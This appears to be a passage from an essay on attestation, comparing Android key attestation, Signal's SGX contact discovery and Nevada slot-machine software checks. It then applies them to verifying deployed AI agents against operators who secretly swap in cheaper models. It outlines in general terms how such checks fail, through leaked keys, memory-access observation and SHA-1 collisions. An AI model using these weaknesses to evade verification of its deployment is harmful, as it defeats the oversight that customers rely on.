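The certificate also names the app that asked for the key, but this is weaker evidence. The operating system supplies the name and the secure hardware only signs it, so the Android Open Source Project describes it as the platform's "belief". On a phone with an altered operating system, any app could pose as the official licence app. The certificate therefore lists facts from the operating system separately from those from the secure hardware. A server should rely on the operating system's list only if the phone is locked and in the verified state.

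### What happens when phone keys leak

*Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that makers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch attestation key from Google in each phone at the factory. If such a key leaks, people can copy it to other phones. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* notes that attestations made with the copies look valid until Google revokes the key. An unlocked phone could then report that it was locked and verified. Google forbids makers from leaving these keys unencrypted on the phones they sell, but a fully automatic test for this isn't practical, so Google relies partly on the makers' assurances and on audits.

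Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestations in use, searching social media and receiving reports from researchers. It usually revokes them within several days. But revoking a factory key can also lock honest owners out of services. According to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, only a repair by the manufacturer could fix this. Google considers the scale of the disruption when deciding how quickly to revoke a key, so a leaked key that affects many phones may stay usable for longer.

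*Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022) describes Google's longer-term answer, Remote Key Provisioning. Each phone generates a permanent key pair, and the maker sends only the public half to Google. The phone later creates new attestation keys and sends Google a request to certify them, signed with its permanent key. The certificates generally last up to two months. Google can stop issuing them to phones with a known flaw and resume once the flaw is fixed. It can also revoke a single phone's keys without affecting other phones.

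The change has been slow. Google originally planned to require the new system in Android 13, but according to Android Developers, Android 16 is the first version whose new phones use it exclusively. Google also advises server operators to accept factory keys with expired certificates from phones launched before 2021, unless the keys are on the revocation list. A key copied from an old phone can therefore keep working until someone notices the copying and adds the key to the list.

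The new certificates may contain the approximate number of certificates that Google has issued to the phone in the past 30 days. A number far above average could mean that somebody is using one genuine phone to obtain certificates for many others.

### Signal's check of its own server

When somebody installs Signal, the app sends information about the phone's contacts to a server to find out which of them already use Signal. Sophos' *Signal apps address book security could upset governments* (2017) quotes Signal's concern that an intruder could change the service to record these requests, or that a government agency could order such a change.

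Signal solved this by moving the lookup into an SGX enclave. SGX was meant partly to let media companies check a customer's computer before sending it a film. In Signal's *Technology preview*, the customer's app checks the company's server instead. The app opens an encrypted connection to the enclave and compares the measurement in the enclave's attestation report with an expected value built into the app. If the two differ, the app should stop before sending any contacts.

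Signal chooses the measurement its app expects, so a match alone doesn't protect users against Signal. But Signal also publishes the enclave's source code, so outsiders can rebuild the enclave and compare measurements. For Signal's first contact discovery service, Ecosyste.ms' *Private Contact Discovery Service (Beta)* gives a command that builds the enclave in a fixed Docker environment. If an outsider gets the same measurement as the one in the app, Signal can't switch to an enclave that records contacts without releasing a new version of the app.

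Anyone can make this comparison, but no one is required to. Academic researchers have run Signal's published code, but they were comparing its speed with that of their own designs. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) describes an adaptation of Intel's development kit that lets people build SGX enclaves reproducibly with Nix, which should make outside checks easier in general. No one seems to keep a regular public record of who has rebuilt each Signal release, so an ordinary user can't tell whether anyone has checked the one their phone accepts.

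A successful rebuild also doesn't show whether the enclave leaks information as it runs. Whoever controls the server may be able to see which parts of its encrypted memory the enclave reads. If looking up a phone number always read the same location, an observer could look up a known number, note the location, and then watch for other users' requests that read it. The Register's *Signal taps up Intel's SGX to (hopefully) stop contacts falling into hackers* (2017) reports that Signal stored contacts in an "oblivious" table, designed to hide its contents and layout from such an observer. Signal's *Technology Deep Dive* describes later work on a faster method called oblivious RAM, which disguises the pattern of reads.

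Users also depend on Intel and on the people who run the servers. The code for Signal's current service has "Icelake" in its name, which is also Intel's name for a design used in third-generation Xeon processors. WireTap, a physical attack, worked on that generation, and the data centre's own staff would be best placed to try such an attack on Signal.

### How Nevada checks slot machines

Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) requires every wager on a gambling machine to return at least 75% on average. Suppose a $1 game pays $2 with a probability of 20%, $10 with 3%, and $100 with 0.1%. Its average return is

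0.2 × $2 + 0.03 × $10 + 0.001 × $100 = $0.80,

or 80%. If somebody changed the program so that the $100 prize never came up, the return would drop to 70%, which is illegal. A player would probably not notice, because even an honest machine has a 37% chance of going 1,000 games without paying that prize. An inspector who hashed the program would see at once that it had changed.

The hash is useful only if somebody independent has examined the original program. In Nevada, private laboratories registered with the state do this. Their owners and employees may not have a financial interest in any company that makes or operates gambling equipment, or help design such equipment. Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI Standards Composite Submission Requirements* (2016) lists a source code review, a statistical analysis and software verification for the part of the program that generates random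 numbers.

The laboratory then states, in a report signed under penalty of perjury, that the source code it reviewed produced software "materially identical" to the finished product, a looser standard than a bit-for-bit match. The report also lists a hash of every relevant file as it would appear on an installed machine. The regulation specifies SHA-1, although the state can approve another method. Since 2017 researchers have been able to construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest manufacturer could in principle submit one and install the other.

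The state may also ask for two working models of the machine, take them apart, and require a trial of up to 180 days in a casino. After approval, the manufacturer needs written permission before changing any software that affects who wins.

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier* lets casinos and other licence holders hash a game program and look up its approval status. The Board tries to update the database every week, so the reference value comes from the regulator rather than the casino. Checking a machine can be quick. For example, Missouri's *Mo. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 45-5.192* requires newer machines to have a port that lets an inspector verify the software without opening the locked compartment. South Dakota's *S.D. Admin. R. 20:18:17:02* instead requires machines with alterable storage to authenticate their own critical files. This can detect damaged files, but it is less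 reliable against someone who has also replaced the checking program.

Casinos can't easily prepare for a visit. According to Police Magazine's *Nevada's Gaming Control Board*, the Board has more than 90 enforcement agents, who work in plain clothes and generally don't identify themselves until they need to act. Nevada Revised Statutes' *NRS 463.140* (2013) allows agents to inspect gambling premises and seize equipment on the spot. A casino that operates an unapproved machine can face disciplinary action. The state can also revoke a machine's approval, and the revocation stays in force while the manufacturer appeals. If the Commission finds a laboratory unsuitable, every licensed manufacturer has to stop working with it, and the machines it certified may lose their approval.

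The best-known failure came from inside the regulator. In the early 1990s Ronald Harris, whose job at the Board was to look for flaws in gambling software, altered some slot machines to pay out when somebody inserted coins in a particular pattern. He later worked out how to predict the winning numbers in electronic keno, a lottery-like game. Investigators caught him in 1995 after an accomplice tried to collect a jackpot in Atlantic City. Comparing hashes could have exposed the altered slot machines, if someone other than Harris had done it. It wouldn't have helped with the keno game, because the flaw was in the genuine program.

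### The three practices compared

| | Android phones | Signal's contact discovery | Nevada slot machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A key is in secure hardware on a phone in a stated condition | The server runs the published program | The machine runs an approved program |
| Source of the reference value | The phone's maker, with certificates from Google | Signal, though outsiders can recalculate it | An independent laboratory and the regulator |
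| Who checks | The server of the app or service | The user's app | Inspectors and casinos |
| After a mismatch | The server can refuse the phone | The app should send nothing | Seizure, discipline or loss of approval |
| Main weakness | Leaked keys | Few people may rebuild the code, and the hardware may fail | Corrupt insiders and flaws in approved programs |

### What would work for agents

Short-lived keys for individual machines would be the easiest of these safeguards to adopt. If the shop runs its refund agent on twenty servers, a registry could give each server its own certificate, valid for a few days, and renew it only after a new attestation. If someone stole one server's key, the shop would not have to replace the keys on the other nineteen. The registry could also count the offers each server signs, much as Google counts certificates. If one attested server appeared to sign more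 offers than it could compute, the shop might be passing off answers from other machines as that server's.

Revocation may work less well for agents than for phones. People share leaked phone keys online, which helps Google find them, but a shop that extracted a key from its own server to forge attestation reports would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

Outsiders could check the agent's container by rebuilding it, though Signal's example suggests that a registry shouldn't rely on volunteers to do this. The registry could require a signed statement from an independent builder before listing D. The weights are harder to check because outsiders usually can't reproduce them, and the developer may not let anyone see them.

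Nevada's laboratories read source code that manufacturers don't publish, and the regulation requires them to keep it confidential. A laboratory could handle secret weights in the same way. With access to a closed model, it could calculate W from the files, test the same files, and sign a statement containing W and the results. The supplier would then have a reference value that came from neither the shop nor the developer, and could compare it with the value in an attestation report or a proof of inference. The tests would be less conclusive than those on a slot machine, because a laboratory can calculate a slot machine's average return from its program but can only try a sample of the requests that a model might receive.

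Approving each change in advance would be difficult for agents that change every week. Nevada makes this easier for slot machines by exempting graphics and sound, unless players need them to understand the game. It isn't clear what a registry could safely exempt for an agent, since even style instructions in the system prompt can matter, as Anthropic found with Claude Code. Nevada's emergency rule might be more useful. It lets the regulator approve an urgent fix by telephone or in person, and the manufacturer then has 15 days to file the written request. A registry that accepted signed emergency releases could set a similar deadline for submitting them.

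Unannounced inspection is the hardest safeguard to copy. State inspectors have a legal right to enter the building where a slot machine is kept, whereas the refund agent's server may be in another country. The supplier could ask for a right of inspection in its contract, but would have to pay for the visits. It would be cheaper to disguise test questions as normal use, although the tester would see only the agent's answers, not its software.

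Penalties depend on how much a cheat can save and how likely someone is to catch it. A shop that saves $3 a day by using a cheaper model saves about $1,100 a year. If it has a 5% chance of being caught in that year, a penalty of more than

$1,100 / 0.05 = $22,000

would make the swap a bad bet. A contract with an identifiable company could include a penalty of that size. For a reseller that saves one cent on each of a million requests a day, the same calculation gives about $73 million. Nevada can threaten a manufacturer with the loss of its licence, which may be worth that much. But individuals without a transparent identity run most of the resellers that Zhang and colleagues found, so a customer would have little hope of collecting anything from them.
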